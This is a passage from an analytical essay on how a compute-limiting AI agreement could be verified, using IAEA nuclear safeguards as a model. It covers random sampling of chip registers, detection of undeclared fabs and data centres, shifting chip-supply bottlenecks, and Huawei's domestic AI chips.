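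Shavit is less worried about old chips. Shavit accepts that chips already sold set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors could reliably detect, but expects them to matter less as newer chips overtake them. That is reasonable if the aim is to monitor the largest runs of the day, which keep growing, but not for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which fixes a limit and may also cap production. Under a fixed limit, the absolute amount of computing power in old chips matters, and a production cap keeps their share of the total from falling.

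### Checking a list by sample

No inspectorate could look at 20 million chips every year. Shavit was the first to work out in detail how inspectors might check AI chips by random sampling instead. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. If a proportion d of the entries is false, the number of checks needed to find at least one with probability p is

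n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − d)

Detecting a 1 per cent discrepancy with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 checks. The total number of chips barely affects this number. The same 299 checks would be enough for a list of 100,000 chips with 1,000 missing or a list of 20 million with 200,000 missing.

The second case shows the weakness of the method. An agreement with a fixed limit couldn't tolerate 200,000 missing chips, so its inspectors would have to look for a much smaller missing proportion. The numbers below are for a list of 20 million.

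| Chips missing | Share of the list | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 59,800 |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 3.4 million |

Inspectors therefore need to make more checks as the monitored stock grows. If the list doubles and the number of missing chips that would matter stays the same, they need about twice as many.

CNAS applied the same formula to American export controls. To be 90 per cent confident that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips in any six-month period, officials would need to check about one chip in 2,000 each year, or roughly 500 checks for a million exported chips. The working paper suggested that owners could post the selected chips to an American trade office at short notice. It estimated the cost at about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and equipment that the programme would need anyway.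 Increasing the number of checks from 500 to 5,000 would add less than $1 million.

Mailing a chip shows that its owner still has access to it, but gives only indirect evidence of where it was. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares other ways of checking. Visits are effective but expensive. An inspector could direct a video tour instead, although the owner might fake it with AI. A third method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. This method is cheap but provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using signals routinely and following up anomalies with a video tour or a visit.

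These methods can detect a listed chip that is not where it should be, but not a chip that was never listed, because inspectors draw the numbers of the chips they check from the list. A country that accurately registered 95 per cent of its chips and left out the rest would pass every random check. Inspectors could partly make up for this by also picking chips they see in a data centre and looking for them in the register. This would expose unlisted chips at declared sites, but not at undeclared ones. The makers' records are therefore essential, because they are the only list that the chips' present owner did not write.

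### Sampling for misuse

Shavit wanted random checks to show how a chip had been used as well as where it was. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the chip's serial number, collect the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. Inspecting one chip from a forbidden run could be enough to expose it.

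The formula stays the same, but d becomes the proportion of all chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a fingerprint. Shavit assumed that a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one over 30 days. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days would need about 49,000 H100s at full speed. If the world had 10 million H100s, d would be 0.47 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 490 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

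Shavit calculated how many checks a year would be needed for several sizes of run, again with 10 million H100s and a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end.

| Size of the training run | Checks a year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020) | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations | 58 |

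Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the listed size, because a fingerprint from the permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation. For runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the world if each checked 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a future stock equal to 30 million H100s. The world has probably passed that already, but the number of checks needed would rise only in proportion to the stock.

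The larger difficulty is that chips now in use don't save such fingerprints, and owners may be unable to adapt many older chips. Shavit also expected that some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing.

### A significant quantity of chips

Inspectors would need to know how many missing chips should worry them. The IAEA's significant quantity is a mass, but a threshold for chips would also have to account for time, because even a small number of chips can reach any training limit if they run long enough.

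Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed proposals for AI agreements and found four that set a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit at 10²⁷. The table again assumes that an H100 works at 40 per cent of its peak.

| Limit | H100s needed in 30 days | H100s needed in a year |
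|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 960 | 79 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9,600 | 790 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 960,000 | 79,000 |

The proposals differ by a factor of 1,000, so there is no agreed significant quantity even among people who want an agreement. Choosing a detection time of a month instead of a year makes another twelvefold difference. Inspectors who were sure to notice missing chips within a month could ignore a loss that would be serious if it went unnoticed for a year. A compute agreement would therefore have to choose its significant quantity and detection time together, since chips do more computation the longer they are missing. The IAEA can choose them separately because 8 kg of plutonium makes one bomb whether it has been missing for a week or a decade.

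Scher and colleagues set their threshold for a declared cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, well below the 79 in the table. They assume lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, and slightly better use of the chip. On those assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 32 could do it in one. They also chose 16 because that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own so many.

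The threshold of 16 resembles the IAEA's exemption for small holdings more than its significant quantity. But that exemption covers a state's total holdings, whereas the threshold applies to each cluster. A country could have any number of clusters just below it, and a hundred of them would contain about 1,600 H100s. The draft forbids owners to connect such clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring, but someone would have to notice violations.

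A significant quantity is also of little use if inspectors can't find it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine where each method of enforcement stops working, and conclude that outsiders could still detect most undeclared sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners weren't trying to hide them. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s would fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A site able to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year should therefore be visible, but one that could reach only 10²⁵ probably would not be. At the lower limits, inspectors would depend almost entirely on the chip accounts.

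### A threshold that falls each year

The amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

Suppose negotiators feared models that took 10²⁷ operations to train, and set the significant quantity at 79,000 H100s running for a year. After one year of such progress, 26,000 would be enough to train an equally capable model. After two years the number would be 8,800, which would fit in a site smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten trust satellites to find. After five years it would be about 330. To keep up, inspectors would have to roughly triple the number of random checks each year, even if nobody made another chip.

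Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. A discovery of that size would reduce the number of chips needed from 79,000 to about 11,000 before inspectors had time to change their procedures.

If each year 5 per cent of the chips in the five unlocated units failed and training became three times as efficient, the surviving chips could do the work of 14 of the original units after one year and 41 after two. Waiting for old chips to wear out would reduce the danger only if progress in training methods almost stopped. Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict research into better training methods as well as the chips, although they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

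## Whether chips could be made at an undeclared plant

Even accurate chip accounts would leave out chips from a factory that inspectors didn't know about. Nuclear inspectors met this problem in Iraq, where for years they checked the declared nuclear material and found it in order while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly on the same site.

### Four locations at Tuwaitha

Tuwaitha was a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Before 1991, inspectors had access to only four places there: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small pilot plant for making fuel. Yet every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, according to PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, one of a series of interviews from an American government laboratory. In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a veteran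 of the later inspections says the earlier visits took place in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work in between.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. They found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which, Tuwaitha, Iraq had declared, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank.

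The strategic-point rule could not have revealed the other twenty-nine. The IAEA chooses strategic points from design information that the state supplies, so an undeclared plant has none. The material accounts were little help either, because Iraq could use uranium that was not in them, including some from its own phosphate plant.

Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret plants instead, possibly because the accounting at safeguarded plants worked well enough to deter diversion.

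Baker also collected experts' explanations for why the drafters of INFCIRC/153 left this gap. The drafters apparently expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and thought that most states lacked the skill to build a complete fuel cycle. They also had no good method for finding such plants, and governments would not have accepted inspectors roaming the country. People now give much the same reason about skill for not worrying about secret fabs.

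### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997, and states adopt it voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, explains the terms in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. A state that adopts the protocol must declare its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. The declaration includes centrifuge manufacture, so the protocol covers workshops that ordinary safeguards leave out. Inspectors can enter some declared plants with two hours' notice, and can ask to visit "any location" with 24 hours' notice.

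Inspectors have only a limited right of access to places a state has not declared. Baker explains that they must begin with environmental samples, and may look around or use other instruments only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way. The veteran of the Iraqi inspections doubts that any government would agree to the powers inspectors had in Iraq after the war unless it had lost a war itself.

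By December 2021, 138 states had put a protocol into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iraq is one of them (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Even with a protocol in effect, establishing that a country has no secret plants takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this in 60 of the 132 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol.

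### Dust and routes to a weapon

Environmental sampling works because nuclear processes leave traces that are very hard to clean away. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the particles. They can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, and by 2021 inspectors had collected about 15,000 samples in 84 countries. The particles can show the enrichment level and when plutonium was last purified.

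*Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) describes how, in the summer of 1991, analysts found uranium dust from Iraq with so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. Experts had thought nobody still used that method. The dust helped inspectors uncover Iraq's electromagnetic plant. Iraq had built the plant's equipment almost entirely at home and told hardly anyone, while its centrifuge programme bought parts abroad and left many traces. Someone watching Iraq's purchases might have noticed the centrifuges, but probably not the electromagnetic plant.

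The IAEA also changed how it decides what to look for. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets three objectives for a state under full safeguards: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts work out the technically plausible routes to weapon material, without judging whether the state intends to use them, and decide how to detect each step.

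In the agency's example, a state has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor and separate the plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors would have four chances to detect the scheme, two of them at sites they already visit.

A chip inspectorate could easily copy this method. One route to a forbidden training run might combine unrecorded wafers from a known fab, hidden memory stacks, a secret packaging plant and a secret data centre. A secret fab would replace only the known fab as the source of wafers, and the state would still have to hide the memory stacks, the packaging plant and the data centre.

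### What a fab gives away

Sampling is much harder to copy. A cloth wiped across a surface in a fab might pick up copper or tungsten, but every advanced fab uses those metals, so they would not show whether the wafers were for AI chips or phones. Inspectors would therefore need the right to go in and look without having to take samples first. They would recognise a working fab at once from its cleanroom and tools, but they would need to know which building to enter.

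Baker suggests finding undeclared fabs by using satellites and other intelligence to look for construction, and by monitoring what fab suppliers sell. Challenge inspections would then settle any suspicions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar methods. Nobody has tried these methods on a state that was hiding an advanced fab, and the evidence for them is uneven.

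The best evidence concerns chipmaking tools. An advanced fab needs hundreds of machines of many different kinds, and some kinds have only one or two good suppliers, whose engineers install and maintain them. Iraq's centrifuge purchases show that buying such equipment leaves traces, although nobody put them together in time. Tracking purchases reveals less when a state makes its own equipment, as Iraq did for its electromagnetic enrichment plant. This limitation matters most for China, which already makes many of its own chip tools, is working on lithography, and owns many imported machines. Inspectors would need a list of the tools already in the country as well as records of new sales.

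The construction of a leading fab is easy to see because the building is very large and takes years to finish and equip. But from above, a fab for AI chips looks much like a fab for ordinary ones, and China has built many of those. Inspectors could use satellite images to choose which factories to visit, but probably not to tell what each one made.

Electricity use has the same weakness. A leading fab draws 100 megawatts or more around the clock and uses tens of thousands of tonnes of water a day. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data centre's steady power use can be hard to distinguish from that of smelters, paper mills and fabs. A secret fab's power use could go unnoticed for the same reason, and its owner could also generate the power privately. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a known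 fab has shut down, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

Fabs also need silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and very pure gases, which a small number of companies supply. Inspectors could compare those companies' sales with declared production. This would work well against a large secret fab but poorly against a small one, whose purchases would be hard to notice among the millions of wafers the world's chipmakers use each month.

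Staff might also give away a secret fab. It would need many engineers with rare experience, and their former colleagues might notice where they had gone. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They expect such measures to be ready within a year. But relying on whistleblowers is risky, since apparently only the core group working on Iraq's electromagnetic programme knew what was going on.

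Nuclear inspectors have depended on governments for information about secret plants. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special post-war powers. Sampling then helped to confirm suspicions. At three suspected sites in Iran, for example, inspectors found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. A chip inspectorate would also need tips, but would have no comparable way to confirm what a dismantled fab had made.

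### How small a secret fab could be

A commercial fab is far harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium takes 5,360 of these units, so the centrifuges would draw about 31 kilowatts on average, less than a typical supermarket. Older centrifuges need several times as much, but that is still very little. Iran built its Fordow plant, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain. It disclosed the plant to the IAEA in 2009, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence already knew about it.

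A leading fab costs about $20 billion and draws over 3,000 times as much power as that hypothetical centrifuge plant. Chip fabrication is therefore much harder than enrichment to duplicate in secret.

But commercial fabs are so large because their owners want to sell hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. A state breaking an agreement could manage with far fewer. The table shows how many wafers would yield enough chips to complete a training run in a year, assuming 45 working dies per wafer and chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, has a die as large as the H100's but is about an eighth as fast. TSMC made it without EUV lithography.

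| Size of the training run | Wafers of H100-class dies | Wafers of V100-class dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 18 | 141 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 176 | 1,410 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,760 | 14,100 |

A fab that makes 10,000 wafers a month would produce 1,760 wafers in less than a week. The minimum size of a secret fab therefore depends less on how many wafers it must make than on how many kinds of tool it needs. Even a single wafer of H100-class dies has to go through nearly the whole sequence of operations. A small line could run with one or a few machines of each kind, though most would be idle much of the time.

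Research centres show that such lines can exist. Imec, a Belgian institute, runs EUV processes in a cleanroom far smaller than a TSMC fab's. But making a few wafers for research is easier than reliably making large working dies. A new secret line would probably ruin most of its early wafers, so it might have to start several times as many wafers as the table shows.

### Whether hidden data centres are the harder problem

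Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of how large and complex it would have to be, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They think that as dangerous models come to need less computing, smaller and simpler fabs will be enough, and secret ones will become feasible. Even then, they argue, fabs would be larger and easier to find than the data centres using the chips, so inspectors would become unable to find hidden data centres before they became unable to find hidden fabs.

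The paper gives no figures for the size, cost or power use of a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret fabs are infeasible because the supply chain has so few companies. That is convincing for a country that would have to buy everything abroad, but less so for China, where SMIC already makes AI chips without EUV machines. American inspectors would worry most about a secret fab built by the Chinese government, which would already have many of the necessary tools and engineers and would mainly have difficulty hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not worked out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

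The prediction that secret fabs will become feasible seems right, though the change may be abrupt. A lower limit immediately reduces the number of wafers needed, but the fab still has to be almost as complex until an older generation of chips is good enough. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, they would make up for the V100's lower speed in about two years.

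At low compute limits, a hidden data centre is clearly harder to find than a hidden fab. A run of 10²⁵ operations in a year needs about 790 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Any fab able to make those chips would be larger and need far more unusual equipment. At 10²⁷ operations the comparison is less certain, because the 79,000 H100s required would draw about 80 megawatts, possibly more than a small secret fab would. But satellites would have a good chance of finding a data centre that large.

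Using older technology would also make the data centre harder to hide. V100s need about 3.4 times as much electricity as H100s for the same amount of computing, so to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, the V100s alone would draw 19 megawatts, compared with 5.6 megawatts for H100s. A state that chose the simpler fab might therefore need a data centre above 10 megawatts, the smallest size at which satellite searches have worked, unless it spread the chips over several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, since it comes from a single analysis. They also think an owner who tried hard enough might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

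Hidden data centres are also more urgent because they can run on chips hidden before the agreement began. A secret fab would matter more over time, as those chips failed and needed replacing. If a country had a million hidden chips and 5 per cent failed each year, a small production line could replace them with about 1,100 wafers of H100-class dies a year.

Undeclared fabs have nevertheless received little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Three of the proposals include fab inspections, but no category covers finding undeclared fabs.

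### Undeclared output at a known fab

A state that already has an advanced fab can cheat more easily there than at a secret plant. Baker distinguishes three ways to make unrecorded chips: under-reporting what the declared machines produce, adding undeclared machines to a declared fab, and building a secret fab. Power use, chemicals, tools and staff might reveal a secret fab, but they reveal very little at a declared one because they all have an innocent explanation there.

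The number of wafers to hide is also small. A fab that produces 120,000 wafers a year would have to hide 176 of them, or about one in 680, to make enough H100-class chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Inspectors have the advantage of knowing where to go. Baker proposes installing instruments on the machines, or on their power supplies, to record how much the machines produce, and comparing the results with the fab's purchases of materials. Inspectors would also check the building against its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the entrances and exits for machine parts coming in and chips going out. Scher and Thiergart rate continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, stock checks and employee interviews, as highly feasible within a year.

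*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes inspecting fabs, periodically or continuously, to determine how many chips they make and of what kind. It cites New START, a nuclear arms treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, as a precedent for on-site inspections, mainly at data centres. Inspectors who visited one fab 18 times a year would come about every 20 days, so a wafer that spent three months in production would be there for four or five visits. But 18 visits a year would be far too few to cover all the fabs in a large country. Iraq's use of its inspected buildings between April and November is a good argument for continuous monitoring.

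Secret facilities most threaten an agreement that relies on inspecting data centres, because a small data centre needs no rare equipment apart from the chips. They also seriously threaten one that relies on inspecting packaging plants, since a packaging line is fairly easy to set up. Fabs and HBM plants are much harder to duplicate.

Among chip-making plants, undeclared output threatens inspections most at fabs, because AI wafers share the production line with many other kinds. It is less of a threat at packaging plants, where inspectors can compare the number of dies with the number of memory stacks. The equivalent at a declared data centre is an undeclared training run, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips.

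Good accounting at the HBM makers would help against both secret fabs and undeclared wafers, because most AI dies are of little use without memory. To evade that accounting, a state would need hidden memory stacks or a secret source of new ones.

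## Whether the chosen stage would stay the right one

Accounts at the memory makers are useful only while AI chips need HBM. In early 2026 Huawei was already mass-producing an AI chip that apparently does not use it. Cases like this support the objection that the chip industry is too commercial, and changes too quickly, for a treaty to fix a list of strategic points.

### Where the shortage was

Logic wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but the tightest of the three has changed about once a year. In September 2023 TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the AI chip shortage on packaging. By late 2024 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive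 said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years but was still a bottleneck, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*.

TSMC kept adding packaging lines, and memory became the tighter limit during 2025. The four designers took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of that year, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100.

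Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) judged in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published in March, that wafers had become the main limit. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving to TSMC's three-nanometre process, and TSMC had no floor space for more machines until it finished new buildings. Chiam and colleagues treat power for data centres as an earlier constraint. CNAS (2026) found in May that company leaders consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on their plans.

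By autumn the shortages overlapped. Three-nanometre wafers, two-nanometre wafers and packaging were all short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Memory makers had reportedly settled much of their 2027 allocation by August (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). In October, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 and said long-term agreements already covered more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). TSMC expected its supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking whether its customers would have enough electricity and data centres (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

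Both companies were talking to investors who feared a slowdown in AI spending, so they had a reason to emphasize strong demand. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, describes the opposite risk, that memory makers will end up with too much capacity.

### Limiting chips and counting them

A government that wants to restrict supply has to follow these shortages closely. Suppose in one month the memory makers can supply enough for 100,000 chips, the fabs can supply enough for 120,000, and the packaging plants can assemble 150,000. The world gets 100,000 chips. If the government shuts a fifth of the packaging lines, output stays the same, because the rest can still assemble 120,000. If it withholds a tenth of the memory, the world loses 10,000 chips.

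An inspector at the packaging plants would count correctly both before the memory cut (100,000 chips) and after it (90,000). The inspector only needs every chip to pass through the plants, whether or not packaging is the scarce step. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. A smaller shortfall would make packaging a weaker chokepoint, but inspectors could count chips there just as well because nearly every high-end AI chip still goes through it.

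| Stage | When it was the tightest limit | Do AI chips have to pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2023 to early 2025 | Nearly all high-end ones, by several methods |
| HBM | 2025, and perhaps again from late 2026 | Most, but apparently not Huawei's Ascend 950PR |
| Leading-edge wafers | 2026 | All need a logic die, but Huawei's come from an older process |
| Power | At times, for data centres | All need it to run, but it gives inspectors nothing to count |

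When there is too little power to run all the finished chips, some are stored in warehouses. A government could then slow AI development by refusing grid connections, but an inspector who counted only the chips in data centres would miss those in storage.

Scarcity eventually affects the count, because buyers look for ways around a scarce stage. Nvidia went to Amkor to package some of its chips for China, and Amazon and Google have begun to adopt Intel's packaging method. The memory shortage seems to have led Huawei to design a chip without HBM, and Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its next flagship, according to Epoch AI. The scarcest stages are therefore the most likely to become avoidable.

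The objection that fab inspectors would spend their time on other industries' chips is also becoming weaker, at least for TSMC's three-nanometre lines. The four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so an inspector sampling wafers at random would mostly have looked at chips for phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's three-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Those forecasts include ordinary processors and network chips for AI servers.

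### From diffusion to centrifuges

Enrichment technology has changed too, though over decades. The first very large plants used gaseous diffusion, in which operators pump uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers more than a thousand times. The American diffusion plant that began operating at Oak Ridge in 1945 was about half a mile long. Diffusion uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, nearly fifty times as much as a modern centrifuge. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year would take an average of 1.5 megawatts by diffusion, compared with 31 kilowatts by centrifuge, and a diffusion plant that small would be impractical to build.

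When governments agreed on INFCIRC/153, diffusion plants in nuclear-weapon states supplied nearly all the enriched uranium on the Western market. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed a treaty in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and the Soviet Union was already replacing its diffusion plants with centrifuges. The last large Western diffusion plants closed in France in 2012 and the United States in 2013.

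Safeguards adapted slowly to centrifuges. Governments settled the rules for entering centrifuge halls eleven years after INFCIRC/153, and did not settle the rules for declaring centrifuge manufacture until 1997. But nobody had to choose a new stage, because the IAEA text lists "an isotope separation plant" among the facilities it covers and defines enrichment as a ratio of isotopes, without mentioning diffusion or centrifuges. The same words cover Iraq's electromagnetic machines and would cover lasers. Centrifuges did change where inspectors had to go inside a plant, and they made hidden plants much harder to find.

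### How the nuclear rules change

Some parts of INFCIRC/153 are much easier to change than others. Amending the agreement takes the consent of both the state and the IAEA, although paragraph 23 lets them adopt a simplified procedure for the technical half. The IAEA's Board can raise all states' exemption limits for small holdings at once. The state and the IAEA can also change an inspection ceiling if the Board finds the change reasonable. Changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements, which list each plant's strategic points, do not require amending the agreement.

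Under paragraph 45, a state must send the agency the design of any relevant modification early enough for it to adjust its procedures. Paragraph 47 requires the agency to re-examine a plant's design information when operating conditions change, when safeguards technology improves or when experience suggests a better method. The agency can then revise its choice of strategic points.

Both provisions would be useful at chip plants. TSMC is moving some steps of its three-nanometre process to other fabs to free up capacity, according to Chiam and colleagues. If inspectors counted only finished wafers at the exit, unfinished ones leaving for another building would look like a loss, so they would need advance notice of the move. They would also need notice of changes that involve no construction, such as a switch from phone chips to AI chips. If TSMC had given AI a quarter of the three-nanometre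 wafers it planned to use for phones in 2026, it could have made about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

These arrangements are weak because they depend on consent. States originally had to submit the design of a new plant about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board asked states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build. Iran didn't accept this until 2003, and in 2007 it announced it was returning to the older rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop such an arrangement on its own. In 2009 Iran disclosed the Fordow plant, which was already under construction.

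### Yearly chips and yearly thresholds

Chip plants take long enough to build that inspectors could prepare for them. *台积电法说会*, by 张, reports that TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way in October 2026 and planned 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. Its second Arizona fab was complete by then, but TSMC was still installing equipment and didn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Inspectors would have months to examine such a plant, though they would need more staff as the number of sites grew.

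Products change much faster. Nvidia and Huawei each bring out a new AI chip, or a major revision of one, nearly every year. At that pace, two companies would release about twenty new or revised chips in the eleven years between INFCIRC/153 and the agreement on centrifuge halls.

Some of the new designs will also change what an inspector can count. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack logic dies, which would change the number of dies per package. Epoch AI describes longer-term plans to stack memory directly on the logic die. Packaging plants might then no longer receive separate memory stacks for inspectors to count.

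American export controls have the same difficulty with their thresholds. They rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* covers the first two versions of the controls below, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers the last.

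| Date | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that scored 4,800 and had fast links to other chips | First version |
| October 2023 | No link-speed test; a lower limit of 1,600 for chips with high performance for their size | Designers had got round the link-speed test |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM | Chinese companies could still buy it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000, if memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes a second | Washington chose to consider some sales |

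Even without the other changes, these amount to a major revision every 13 months. The 2026 revision came from a change of policy that an inspection agreement would not have to copy. The 2023 revision is more worrying because Nvidia had responded to the first rule by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips.

Designers will aim just below any threshold that decides whether they can sell a chip. The IAEA's effective kilogram mostly avoids this problem because the weighting rises smoothly above 1 per cent enrichment, so an operator gains little by staying just under a particular level. A compute agreement could likewise count every chip above a low minimum and weight it by performance. Making a chip one per cent slower would then reduce its weighting by one per cent.

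### A second supply chain in China

China's effort to make its own AI chips is a harder test of the chosen stage than any single new design. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for that year.

| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Likely memory |
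|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Inspectors who counted only packages with HBM would miss half of these chips. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, which takes less memory bandwidth than generating answers, so it is probably a poor choice for large training runs. But it has the same logic die as the 950DT, and on paper the 750,000 chips equal about 375,000 H100s. That is under 2 per cent of Nvidia's output but more than 40 per cent of Huawei's.

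Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how far the second chain has come. In November Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified four buildings there with dense cooling equipment. They inferred from details such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades that some of the buildings were running. They estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent range for that total, 36,000 to 141,000, is too wide for satellite images to replace a count.

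Horinger is better evidence that Huawei can fill a large data centre than that China can supply one without foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean makers. With eight memory stacks each, the 910Cs at Horinger would contain 840,000 stacks, and inspectors could look for many of them in Korean sales records. Epoch AI expects the 950 series to depend much more on SMIC, so later sites will probably leave fewer records abroad.

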